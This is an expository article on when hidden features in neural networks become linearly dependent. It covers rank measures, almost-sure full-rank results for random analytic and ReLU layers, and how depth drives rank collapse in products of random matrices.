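# Linear dependence among hidden features in deep networks: what random initialisation prevents and what training does

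## What it means for hidden features to be linearly dependent

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by computing many intermediate numbers, called hidden features. These features are linearly dependent when one of them equals a weighted sum of others on every input under study, which makes that feature redundant. When many features are redundant, a layer with a thousand features may compute no more than a layer with fifty could. This matters to anyone who wants to shrink a network without changing its behaviour. It also matters to the theory of training, because networks that are hard to train often have linearly dependent features.

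### Layers, units and the feature matrix

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector $x$ and produces a new vector with one entry per hidden unit (or neuron). Unit $j$ computes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ using its own weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $\phi$, so its output is $\phi(w_j^\top x + b_j)$. Two common choices of $\phi$ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The last layer is usually a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the final hidden units' outputs with no activation function. The weights in this sum are called the outgoing weights of those units.

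Weight initialisation sets the weights' starting values before training, usually by drawing them independently at random from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. Training then changes the weights by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce the error on a set of examples.

Feeding $n$ inputs through the network and recording the outputs of one layer with $d$ hidden units gives the feature matrix $H$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $i$ holds the layer's response to input $i$, and column $j$ holds unit $j$'s outputs across the $n$ inputs. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses this layout, with a linear readout on top. Other papers, including *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020), put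 inputs in columns. Throughout, rows stand for inputs and columns for units.

### A layer with one unit too many

Take a layer with two input coordinates and three ReLU units, whose weights are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and whose biases are zero. On the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2,2)$ its feature matrix is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&2&2\\3&1&4\\2&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third column is the sum of the first two. This is exact linear dependence: some column equals a weighted sum of other columns.

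Suppose the readout gives the three units outgoing weights $(2,-1,0)$. Its outputs on the four inputs are 2, −2, 5 and 2. The weights $(1,-2,1)$ yield the same four outputs, and so do $(2-t,\,-1-t,\,t)$ for every number $t$, because any weight on the third unit can be offset by taking the same amount away from each of the other two. The data therefore cannot settle which outgoing weights are the right ones. The same algebra shows why the readout gains nothing from the third unit:

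$$w_1h_1+w_2h_2+w_3h_3=(w_1+w_3)\,h_1+(w_2+w_3)\,h_2 .$$

If a third hidden unit's activation is always the sum of two other units' activations, a linear readout can compute the same functions from those two units as from all three. Deleting the third unit and adding its outgoing weight to each of the other two units' outgoing weights would leave the readout's output unchanged.

The deletion leaves the output unchanged on these four inputs. On the input $(-1,2)$, however, the units output 0, 2 and 1, so the third is no longer the sum of the others. With that input as a fifth row, $H$ has three linearly independent columns. Dependence in $H$ is determined by both the network and the set of inputs, so deleting a unit can leave the output unchanged on one set and change it on another.

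Some redundancies hold on every possible input. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) considers two tanh units with the same incoming weights and bias. Their outputs are always equal, so one unit with the combined outgoing weights can replace both. If the incoming weights and biases are exact negatives, so are the outputs, and the units can still be merged. Following Sussmann (1992), *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) calls a network reducible when one with fewer hidden units computes the same function. One cause it lists is a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. Removing that unit doesn't change the function, even if its column in $H$ is linearly independent of the others, so a network can be reducible without having linearly dependent features.

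*Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression* (2020) looks for surplus units by predicting each unit's output as a linear combination of the other units in its layer and measuring the average squared error. An error of zero means the unit is exactly linearly dependent on the others. In real layers, the errors are mostly small but positive, so describing them requires terms other than exact dependence.

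### Two meanings of "independent features"

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent columns it has, which always equals the largest number of linearly independent rows. The rank of $H$ therefore cannot exceed the smaller of $n$ and $d$.

The phrase "independent features" is ambiguous. It can mean that the $d$ columns are linearly independent, so that no unit is redundant, which requires rank $d$ and hence at least as many inputs as units. It can also mean that the $n$ rows are linearly independent, so that no input's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, which requires rank $n$ and hence at least as many units as inputs.

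If the rows of $H$ are linearly independent, the equation $Hw=y$ has a solution $w$ for every vector of labels $y$. A linear readout can therefore fit every possible labelling of the $n$ inputs, including random labels. The matrix above has four rows but rank 2, so a linear readout cannot fit every labelling. For example, no choice of outgoing weights makes the readout equal 1 on all four inputs.

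A layer with 1,000 units evaluated on 100 inputs must have dependent columns, whatever its weights, because a 100-dimensional space can contain at most 100 independent vectors. Its rows may still be independent, and the theorems showing that wide networks can fit any data set are about rows. A reader who sees "the features are linearly independent" and doesn't compare $n$ with $d$ can easily mistake a true statement about rows for an impossible one about columns.

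### Exact and near dependence

A tiny perturbation can remove exact linear dependence. Changing the 4 in the last row of $H$ to 4.001 raises the rank from 2 to 3. The outgoing weights are then unique in principle, but $(2,-1,0)$ and $(1,-2,1)$ still give outputs that differ on only one input, by 0.001. Because of this sensitivity, Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) call rank ill-posed in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*.

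Singular values give a finer description than the rank, which is the number of them that are not zero. $H$ has $q=\min(n,d)$ singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_q\ge 0$. They measure how strongly $H$ stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions in the space of outgoing weights, and their squares are the largest $q$ eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $H^\top H$. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sampling from large matrices*, state as a standard fact that the nearest matrix of rank $k$ lies at a distance of $\sigma_{k+1}$, measured by the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the difference. In the altered example the smallest singular value is below 0.0006, so a change of that size to $H$ is enough to restore exact dependence.

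Hidden features are nearly dependent when a few singular values of $H$ are much larger than the rest, even if $H$ has full rank. Near dependence can slow training in a way that the rank alone does not reveal. If gradient descent fits a linear readout to minimise squared error, the error along each singular direction shrinks at a rate proportional to $\sigma_i^2$. The error therefore shrinks 10,000 times more slowly along a direction with singular value 0.1 than along one with singular value 10.

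### Measures of rank

The most conservative repair is numerical rank, which counts the singular values above a tolerance:

$$\operatorname{rank}_{\text{num}}(H)=\#\{i:\sigma_i>\text{tol}\}.$$

Ipsen and Saibaba describe Matlab's default tolerance as $\max(n,d)$ times the gap between $\sigma_1$ and the next larger floating-point number. Daneshmand and colleagues used a PyTorch routine that treats singular values below $\sigma_1\times d\times10^{-7}$ as zero. Tolerances this small exclude little besides rounding error, so a matrix can count as full rank even when nearly all of its weight lies in one direction.

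Three other measures dispense with a cut-off. Effective rank turns the singular values into proportions and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\operatorname{erank}(H)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Stable rank compares the total squared size of the matrix with its largest direction:

$$\operatorname{srank}(H)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

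The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2$ of the Gram matrix:

$$\operatorname{PR}(H)=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three measures equal $k$, just as the rank does. If the nonzero values become uneven, the measures change but the rank does not. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) illustrates this with the participation ratio, which falls to between $k-1$ and $k$ when one of $k$ equal eigenvalues is reduced slightly.

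Consider a feature matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. None is zero, so the algebraic rank is 3, and the numerical rank is also 3 under either tolerance above. The singular values sum to 11.1, so their proportions are about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. The entropy of these proportions is about 0.353, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 1.42. The stable rank is $(100+1+0.01)/100$, or about 1.01. The participation ratio is $101.01^2/10001.0001$, or about 1.02.

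The gap between 1.42 and 1.01 comes from squaring. The second direction makes up 9% of the total in effective rank but 1% in the other two measures, which use squares. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports both effective and stable rank because stable rank depends mainly on a single dominant direction, while effective rank reflects how many directions contribute overall. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) prove in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* that the order in the example is general, so stable rank never exceeds effective rank, and effective rank never exceeds algebraic rank.

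A low value on any of these measures is weaker evidence of redundancy than it may seem, because differences in scale between units can also produce it. In a diagonal matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, each of three units responds to only one input, a different one for each unit, so no unit can be predicted from the others. In a ReLU network, multiplying the incoming weights and bias of the second unit by 10 and those of the third by 100, then dividing their outgoing weights by the same factors, leaves the network's function unchanged but raises all three measures to 3. Ipsen and Saibaba prove more generally that multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves the rank but can raise the stable rank to the rank itself or lower it almost to 1.

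Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, take a low effective rank to mean that a few units can produce the layer's output. This is a fair interpretation when the columns have similar lengths and point in similar directions, but it is wrong when the low rank comes only from differences in scale. Standardising each unit's outputs across the inputs before comparing units, as *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) does, helps avoid this mistake.

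Centring, which subtracts each column's mean, also changes the answer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their columns tend to share a large common component that inflates $\sigma_1$. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its data before computing effective rank and participation ratio, because the mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum.

### One name, several quantities

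Papers use different names for these measures. Rudelson and Vershynin, whose work is the usual reference for stable rank, called it "numerical rank". Kumar and colleagues use "effective rank" for the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the sum of all singular values. Dohare and colleagues, who study loss of plasticity (a trained network's reduced ability to learn new tasks), call that count "stable rank" and use "effective rank" for the entropy measure. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for experiments on loss of plasticity, uses the same names as Dohare and colleagues.

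*Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses it to mean the entropy measure, computed from covariance eigenvalues instead of singular values. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies the stable-rank formula to the covariance matrix, which raises each singular value to the fourth power instead of the second. For centred features with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, these measures have the following values.

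| Quantity | Value | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero singular values | 3 | rank, algebraic rank |
| Singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum | 2 | effective rank, stable rank |
| Exponential of the entropy of normalised $\sigma_i$ | 1.42 | effective rank |
| Exponential of the entropy of normalised $\sigma_i^2$ | 1.06 | effective rank |
| $(\sum\sigma_i^2)^2/\sum\sigma_i^4$ | 1.02 | participation ratio, effective rank |
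| $\sum\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$ | 1.01 | stable rank, numerical rank |
| $\sum\sigma_i^4/\sigma_1^4$ | 1.0001 | stable rank |

The same matrix can therefore have an "effective rank" of 1.02, 1.06, 1.42 or 2, depending on the formula, so it is safe to compare values from different papers only after checking which formula each one uses.

### Features, weights and Jacobians

The other source of confusion is the choice of matrix. A layer's weight matrix $W$ collects the incoming weights of its units and does not depend on the input. The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to the network's input, and it is evaluated separately at each input. The layer discards small changes to the input in directions that the Jacobian sends to zero. *Learning to Compress* (2024) averages the Jacobian's rank over the data and calls the result local rank. *Implicit Bias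 of Large Depth Networks* (2022) instead takes the largest Jacobian rank over all inputs, as one way to assign a rank to a nonlinear function.

These ranks can disagree in either direction. Let the input be a single number $x$, and let three ReLU units compute $\phi(x)$, $\phi(x-1)$ and $\phi(x-2)$. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the feature matrix is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0\\1.5&0.5&0\\2.5&1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

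which has rank 3. The weight matrix and the Jacobian each have a single column, so their rank is 1. For the opposite case, take three inputs $(1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2)$ and $(3,3,3)$, with the identity matrix as weights and no biases. The weight matrix has rank 3, and so does the Jacobian at each input, but the rows of $H$ are multiples of one another and its rank is 1.

The distinction matters most for rank collapse, in which effective or stable rank falls towards one as depth increases. Daneshmand and colleagues study it in the features, where rank one means that the network maps every input to the same line. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) tracks the features and the input-output Jacobian separately, because a change in a network's design can prevent collapse in one but not the other.

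## Why one random layer almost never produces exact dependence

### Identical starting weights

Exact dependence is easy to produce on purpose. If every unit in a layer starts with the same incoming weights and the same bias, every column of $H$ is the same and the rank is at most 1, however wide the layer. Training does not necessarily repair this. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, study a network $\sum_k a_k\phi(w_k^\top x)$ with one hidden layer and squared error $R$. Its gradients are

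$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_k}=2\sum_i e_i\,\phi(w_k^\top x_i),\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial w_k}=2a_k\sum_i e_i\,\phi'(w_k^\top x_i)\,x_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the network's error on input $i$. The right-hand sides depend on $k$ only through $a_k$ and $w_k$. Two units with equal incoming weights and equal outgoing weights therefore get equal gradients, take equal steps and stay equal for as long as training lasts. If only the incoming weights are equal, the gradients differ by a factor and the units can drift apart.

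Random initialisation breaks this symmetry, because two units with independent Gaussian weights have identical weights with probability zero. Distinct weights alone don't make the columns independent. One unit's output can equal the sum of two others without being a copy of either, so a useful theorem has to rule out every linear relation.

### The probability-zero argument

Take two inputs, the numbers 1 and 2, and two units with an exponential activation and no bias. Then

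$$H=\begin{pmatrix}e^{w_1}&e^{w_2}\\e^{2w_1}&e^{2w_2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det H=e^{w_1+w_2}\,(e^{w_2}-e^{w_1}).$$

A square matrix has dependent columns exactly when its determinant is zero, which happens here only if $w_1=w_2$. The weight pairs that satisfy this equation form a line in the plane of all weight pairs. A line has no area, so a Gaussian draw lands on it with probability zero.

Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves the same for a large family of networks. The activation must be analytic, meaning that its Taylor series around every point converges to the function near that point. Tanh, the sigmoid, softplus and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not, because of its kink at zero. The determinant of a square $H$ is a sum of products of entries, so it is also an analytic function of the weights and biases. By the identity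 theorem, such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. So if one choice of weights and biases gives a nonzero determinant, almost every choice does.

To find that choice for $n$ distinct inputs and $n$ units, Holzmüller picks a direction $u$ along which the projections $t_i=u^\top x_i$ all differ. The next ingredient is a bias $b$ at which the first $n$ Taylor coefficients $c_0,\dots,c_{n-1}$ of $\phi$ are all nonzero, which exists unless $\phi$ is a polynomial of degree below $n-1$. Unit $j$ gets the weights $s_ju$ and the bias $b$, so for small $s_j$ its output on input $i$ is $\sum_k c_k(s_jt_i)^k$. If one expands $\det H$ in powers of the $s_j$, the coefficient of $s_1^0s_2^1\cdots s_n^{n-1}$ is

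$$c_0c_1\cdots c_{n-1}\prod_{i<j}(t_j-t_i).$$

No factor is zero, so the determinant is not the zero function. If the layer has more units than inputs, the argument applies to any $n$ of the units, and if it has fewer, it applies to any $d$ of the inputs. So with probability one, $H$ has rank $\min(n,d)$, the largest its shape allows.

The condition on polynomials matters because, with the activation $t^2$, no biases and inputs of 10 coordinates, every column of $H$ is a combination of the 55 products of two coordinates. The rank is therefore at most 55, however many units the layer has. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026) gives the general limit $\binom{D+q-1}{q}$ for the activation $t^q$ and inputs with $D$ coordinates.

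### The extreme learning machine theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind is false. It concerns extreme learning machines, which are networks whose random hidden weights stay fixed while training fits only the readout. Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006) stated that with $n$ units and $n$ distinct inputs, the feature matrix is invertible with probability one for every infinitely differentiable activation. Holzmüller points out that the constant function zero and the identity are both infinitely differentiable, and they are counterexamples. The theorem is still false if polynomials are excluded. The function that equals $e^{-1/t}$ for positive $t$ and zero otherwise is infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial, but with positive probability a unit's weighted sum is negative on every input, which makes its column all zeros. An analytic function cannot be constant on an interval unless it is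 constant everywhere, which is why the identity theorem can be used for analytic activations but not for all smooth ones.

The faulty proof goes back to Tamura and Tateishi (1997). They derived an infinite system of equations and asserted that it has no solution, but the exponential function meets the conditions they used and solves the system. Nguyen and Hein (2017) gave the earliest correct proof known to Holzmüller, for strictly increasing analytic activations that are bounded or satisfy a growth condition. Holzmüller's proof also covers non-monotone activations such as GELU and SiLU.

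In experiments, Henriquez and Ruz (2017) found that sigmoid feature matrices usually lacked full numerical rank, while Widrow and colleagues (2013) found the opposite. Holzmüller attributes the difference to rounding. A computer can round a very small eigenvalue to zero, and how often such eigenvalues occur depends on the distributions of inputs and weights. Both experiments therefore measured near dependence, and their results are compatible with a theorem about exact rank.

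### Several layers

For a deeper network, Holzmüller shows that a random analytic layer with biases almost surely sends distinct inputs to distinct outputs. For any pair of distinct inputs, the difference between one unit's two outputs is an analytic function of its weights and bias that is not zero everywhere, so it is nonzero with probability one. Since there are finitely many pairs, that single unit almost surely separates all of them. By induction, the inputs stay distinct up to the last hidden layer, where the determinant argument makes the rows of $H$ independent.

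The resulting theorem requires only that the inputs are distinct, the weights and biases have a joint probability density, and the activation is analytic and neither constant nor a polynomial of degree below $n-1$. For the rows to be independent, the last hidden layer needs at least $n$ units, but earlier layers can have any width, even a single unit. So a network can reduce each of 1,000 inputs to one number and still have a next layer of exact rank 1,000. In floating-point arithmetic, most of these directions would be lost to rounding error, and stacking many random layers can gradually have a similar effect.

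Many initialisation schemes set every bias to zero, which violates the density condition. Holzmüller proves a separate theorem for networks without biases, which covers the widely used schemes of Glorot and Bengio (2010) and He and colleagues (2015). Without biases, distinct inputs are no longer enough to rule out dependence. With tanh, for example, the zero input gives a row of zeros, and the inputs $x$ and $-x$ give rows that are negatives of each other. The theorem therefore requires the inputs to be drawn independently from a distribution that gives no single point positive probability, so that such cases almost never occur. It also requires an activation that is not a polynomial with fewer than $d$ nonzero coefficients.

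### Neurons as functions

These theorems assume random weights, but training moves the weights away from their random starting values. Another line of work covers every setting of the weights by treating each unit as a function of the input. Units are linearly dependent as functions if some linear combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, is zero on every input. If $d$ analytic units are independent as functions, the determinant argument works with random inputs in place of random weights, so $H$ almost surely has rank $d$ when at least $d$ inputs are drawn independently from a distribution with a density.

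Luo and colleagues identify exactly which analytic activations make units without biases linearly independent as functions whenever their weight vectors are distinct. These are the activations whose Taylor series at zero has a nonzero constant term, infinitely many nonzero even terms and infinitely many nonzero odd terms. The exponential qualifies. Tanh doesn't, because units with opposite weights have opposite outputs. The sigmoid fails because $\operatorname{sigmoid}(t)+\operatorname{sigmoid}(-t)=1$, which makes four units with weights $w,-w,v,-v$ dependent. Softplus fails because $\operatorname{softplus}(t)-\operatorname{softplus}(-t)=t$. All three failures require opposite weights. Luo and colleagues show that units with these activations are independent if their weight vectors are distinct and nonzero and no two are opposite. Shifting the activation sideways by almost any fixed amount,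 as a shared bias does, also removes the exceptions.

For deeper networks, *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions* (Zhang, 2024) shows that, with most analytic activations and within any bounded set of parameters, units are linearly dependent only if one is zero everywhere, two are constant, or two are identical. This holds at any depth and width. Under these conditions, training can make units redundant on every input only by making some of them constant or exact copies of others.

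### Why ReLU is different

ReLU units can be dependent without being copies. For every $c>0$, $\operatorname{ReLU}(cz)=c\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$, so without biases, units with weights $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$ have proportional columns. A less obvious relation follows from

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-z)=z .$$

Take six units without biases, with weights $w_1$, $-w_1$, $w_2$, $-w_2$, $w_1+w_2$ and $-(w_1+w_2)$, and write $z_1=w_1^\top x$ and $z_2=w_2^\top x$. The first pair combines to $z_1$, the second to $z_2$ and the third to $z_1+z_2$, so

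$$\begin{aligned}&\operatorname{ReLU}(z_1)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-z_1)+\operatorname{ReLU}(z_2)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-z_2)\\&\quad-\operatorname{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-z_1-z_2)=0\end{aligned}$$

on every input. If $z_1=3$ and $z_2=-1$, for instance, the sum is $3-0+0-1-2+0$. None of the six units is zero or constant, and if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are not parallel, no two of them are proportional.

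*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a version with biases. Three units have weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ and biases $-2$, $-1$ and $-1$, and the readout adds their outputs and subtracts 6. Reversing the sign of all these weights and biases and subtracting 10 instead of 6 gives the same function. This contradicts an earlier published lemma that the function computed by a network like this one determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of the units.

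Merging positive multiples and removing units that are constant or have no effect leaves this identity as the only source of dependence. Ramakrishnan's proof uses the fact that a ReLU unit bends where its weighted sum is zero and is linear elsewhere. For a combination of units to be zero everywhere, the bends must cancel. After the merging, two units bend along the same set only if their weights and biases are exactly opposite, and cancelling their bends leaves a linear function. These linear functions must then sum to zero, as they do for the three pairs in the six-unit example.

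If the inputs have at least two coordinates, Gaussian weights almost never give two units parallel weights, so random ReLU units are almost surely independent as functions. On a finite set of inputs they can still be dependent with positive probability, because all the inputs may fall on the same linear piece of each unit. Holzmüller notes that if all inputs and weights are positive, the layer acts as a linear map. With four inputs of two positive coordinates each, four units and no biases, all eight weights are positive with probability 1/256, and the feature matrix then has rank at most 2 instead of 4. So for ReLU, no theorem can guarantee that dependence on a finite set of inputs has probability zero, but one can ask how small that probability becomes as the layer gets wider.

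### How wide a random ReLU layer must be

The answer depends on how similar the inputs are. Becchetti and colleagues assume that the angle between any two of the $n$ inputs lies between $\theta$ and $\pi-\theta$, which excludes pairs that are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. The layer has Gaussian weights and no biases. They prove that $H$ has rank $n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if its width satisfies

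$$d\;\ge\;\frac{8\pi}{\theta}\max\Big\{n,\;4\ln\frac1\delta\Big\}.$$

Neither the input dimension nor the choice of activation appears in the bound, as long as the activation is a threshold function, ReLU, a power of ReLU or another non-polynomial function that scales in the same way. For threshold units, Drago, Bucarelli and colleagues had earlier obtained a width that in general grows exponentially with the number of inputs, in *Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps*.

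The proof adds the columns of $H$ one at a time. Suppose the columns so far span a space $V$ smaller than $\mathbb R^n$. Some nonzero vector $a$ is then perpendicular to all of $V$, and a new unit with weights $w$ adds a new direction whenever

$$F(w)=\sum_i a_i\,\operatorname{ReLU}(x_i^\top w)\neq0 .$$

Each input with $a_i\neq0$ defines a hyperplane in weight space, the set of weights $w$ with $x_i^\top w=0$. The hyperplanes of the $k$ such inputs cut weight space into regions. Within a region, no unit switches on or off for any of these inputs, so $F$ is linear and is either zero throughout the region or nonzero almost everywhere in it. When $w$ crosses the hyperplane of input $i$ alone, the linear formula for $F$ changes by $a_ix_i^\top w$, so it cannot be zero on both sides. At least one of any two neighbouring regions therefore contains weights that add a new direction.

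It remains to show that a random $w$ lands in a good region often enough. Becchetti and colleagues draw a Gaussian $w$, tilt it slightly by adding a small multiple of another independent Gaussian vector, and rescale the result to get a second standard Gaussian vector $\tilde w$. If the multiple is $\theta/k$, each hyperplane separates the two vectors with probability about $\theta/(\pi k)$, so moving from $w$ to $\tilde w$ crosses about $\theta/\pi$ of the $k$ hyperplanes on average. Because the inputs are at least $\theta$ apart, double crossings are rare enough that exactly one crossing occurs with probability at least $\theta/(2\pi)$. Then $w$ and $\tilde w$ lie in neighbouring regions, so at least one of them adds a new direction. Since both have the same distribution, each adds one with probability at least $\theta/(4\pi)$.

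Each new unit therefore raises the rank with probability at least $\theta/(4\pi)$, whatever the earlier units were, until the rank reaches $n$. Reaching rank $n$ takes at most $4\pi n/\theta$ units on average. When the width $d$ is twice this bound, a standard tail bound shows that the rank is below $n$ with probability at most $e^{-d\theta/(32\pi)}$.

For 1,000 inputs at least 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart, the theorem requires about 251,000 units. At that width the failure probability is below $10^{-108}$, so the confidence term doesn't affect the required width. It does for small data sets, and with ten inputs and $\delta=0.01$ the theorem requires about 4,630 units. Halving the minimum angle doubles the required width. Even for perpendicular inputs, the formula gives 16 units per input, whereas a tanh layer with random biases needs one.

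Part of this width is necessary. Becchetti and colleagues place three unit-length inputs $u_-$, $u_0$ and $u_+$ in a plane, at angles $-\theta$, $0$ and $\theta$, so that $u_++u_-=2\cos\theta\,u_0$. Every ReLU unit that is active on both outer inputs, or on neither, satisfies

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(u_+^\top w)-2\cos\theta\,\operatorname{ReLU}(u_0^\top w)+\operatorname{ReLU}(u_-^\top w)=0 .$$

The rank cannot reach 3 until some unit separates the outer inputs, which each unit does with probability $2\theta/\pi$. At $\theta=0.1$ that probability is 6.4%, and it takes 71 units to bring the chance that none separates them below 1%. The theorem requires 4,630 units for the same three inputs, so its constant is larger than necessary here. Together with the requirement of at least $n$ units, examples like this show that the dependence on $n$ is right for a fixed angle and the dependence on $\theta$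 is right for a fixed number of inputs. They don't show that a large data set needs the product $n/\theta$, so 1,000 inputs at 0.1 radians may need far fewer than 251,000 units.

### A lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue

Rank $n$ only says that the smallest singular value $\sigma_n$ of $H$ is not zero. If it is tiny, fitting some labellings requires enormous outgoing weights, because the best general guarantee for the smallest weight vector that fits the labels $y$ is a length of at most $\|y\|/\sigma_n$. Becchetti and colleagues therefore also bound $\sigma_n^2$, the smallest eigenvalue of $HH^\top$, for inputs of length one. For ReLU, with fixed constants $c$ and $C$ that they don't compute, the width

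$$d\ge C\,\frac{n\ln^{3/2}n}{\theta^3}\,\ln\frac n\theta\,\ln\frac n\delta\quad\text{ensures}\quad \sigma_n^2\ge c\,d\,\frac{\theta^3}{\ln^{3/2}n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the angle now multiplies the width by more than eight instead of two. For 1,000 inputs at 0.1 radians and $\delta=0.01$, the expression after $C$ is about 1.9 billion, compared with $n/\theta=10{,}000$ for exact rank.

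For the three inputs in a plane, a unit's outputs break the inputs' linear relation with probability $2\theta/\pi$. When they do, the linear combination that would otherwise be zero is of order $\theta$. Its mean square is therefore of order $\theta\cdot\theta^2=\theta^3$, which is where the cube comes from, and on average each unit adds no more than that to the smallest eigenvalue. A threshold unit's output is discontinuous, so when the unit separates two nearby inputs, its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. The required width then grows only as $1/\theta$, apart from logarithms.

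The lower bound comes from the average of $HH^\top$ per unit, whose entries depend only on the angles between inputs. Becchetti and colleagues write each entry as a power series in the cosine of the angle, with nonnegative coefficients, and keep only the terms of degree $N$ and above. These terms keep their full size in the diagonal entries, where the cosine is 1, and shrink by at least a factor $(\cos\theta)^N$ in the others. For 1,000 inputs at 0.1 radians, $N=1{,}518$ is enough for the diagonal to dominate. For ReLU, the sum of the remaining terms on the diagonal is of order $N^{-3/2}$, here about 1/59,000, and the guaranteed eigenvalue is on the same scale.

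Features can be nearly dependent even when the smallest eigenvalue has a good lower bound, because the largest eigenvalue may be far bigger. For example, with 1,000 perpendicular inputs of length one and a very wide random ReLU layer, the average of $HH^\top$ per unit has $1/2$ on the diagonal and, because of the common component that centring removes, $1/(2\pi)$ everywhere else. One eigenvalue is about 159.5 and the other 999 are about 0.34. The rank is 1,000 and the effective rank about 956, but the stable rank is only about 3.1. The next layer's inputs are no longer perpendicular, since the angle between any two rows of $H$ is about 71 degrees.

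## How depth makes randomly initialised features nearly dependent

A single wide ReLU layer turns perpendicular inputs into feature vectors about 71 degrees apart. Each further random layer brings them closer together, until they all point in almost the same direction. The stable rank falls towards one, although the exact rank can stay at its maximum. This happens because random weight matrices stretch some directions more than others, and because an activation with a non-zero mean adds a common component to every input's features. Linear networks have no activation function, so they show the effect of the weights alone.

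### Products of random matrices

In a deep linear network with $d$ units in every layer, the features after $L$ layers are

$$H_L = X\,W_1W_2\cdots W_L ,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs. A square Gaussian matrix is invertible with probability one, and so is a product of them, so $H_L$ has the same exact rank as $X$ at every depth. The singular values change all the same. Daneshmand and colleagues credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) with the observation that, under the usual initialisation, all but one of them collapse towards zero as depth increases.

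Random matrix theory gives the rate. Multiply a vector by a $d\times d$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. Whatever the vector's direction, its squared length grows by a factor with a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared standard Gaussians. The logarithm of its length after $L$ layers is therefore a sum of $L$ independent terms, and the average growth per layer converges to

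$$\mu_1=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\ln\chi^2_d=\tfrac12\Big(\ln 2+\psi\big(\tfrac d2\big)\Big).$$

Here $\psi=\Gamma'/\Gamma$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For the second singular value, take the parallelogram that two vectors span. Its area is the length of one vector times the part of the other that is perpendicular to it. After the multiplication, that perpendicular part has only $d-1$ random coordinates, so a chi-squared variable with $d-1$ degrees of freedom governs its growth. Continuing in this way gives

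$$\mu_k=\tfrac12\Big(\ln 2+\psi\big(\tfrac{d-k+1}2\big)\Big),\qquad \sigma_k\approx e^{L\mu_k}.$$

The $\mu_k$ are the product's Lyapunov exponents. Forrester (2012), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, attributes the formula to Newman and extends it to complex matrices. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to networks and state the ratio to the largest singular value:

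$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\Big(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}\Big)^{1/L}=\exp\tfrac12\Big(\psi\big(\tfrac{d-k+1}2\big)-\psi\big(\tfrac d2\big)\Big).$$

They print $\psi$ upside down, as $\Gamma/\Gamma'$, but the formula is correct with $\Gamma'/\Gamma$.

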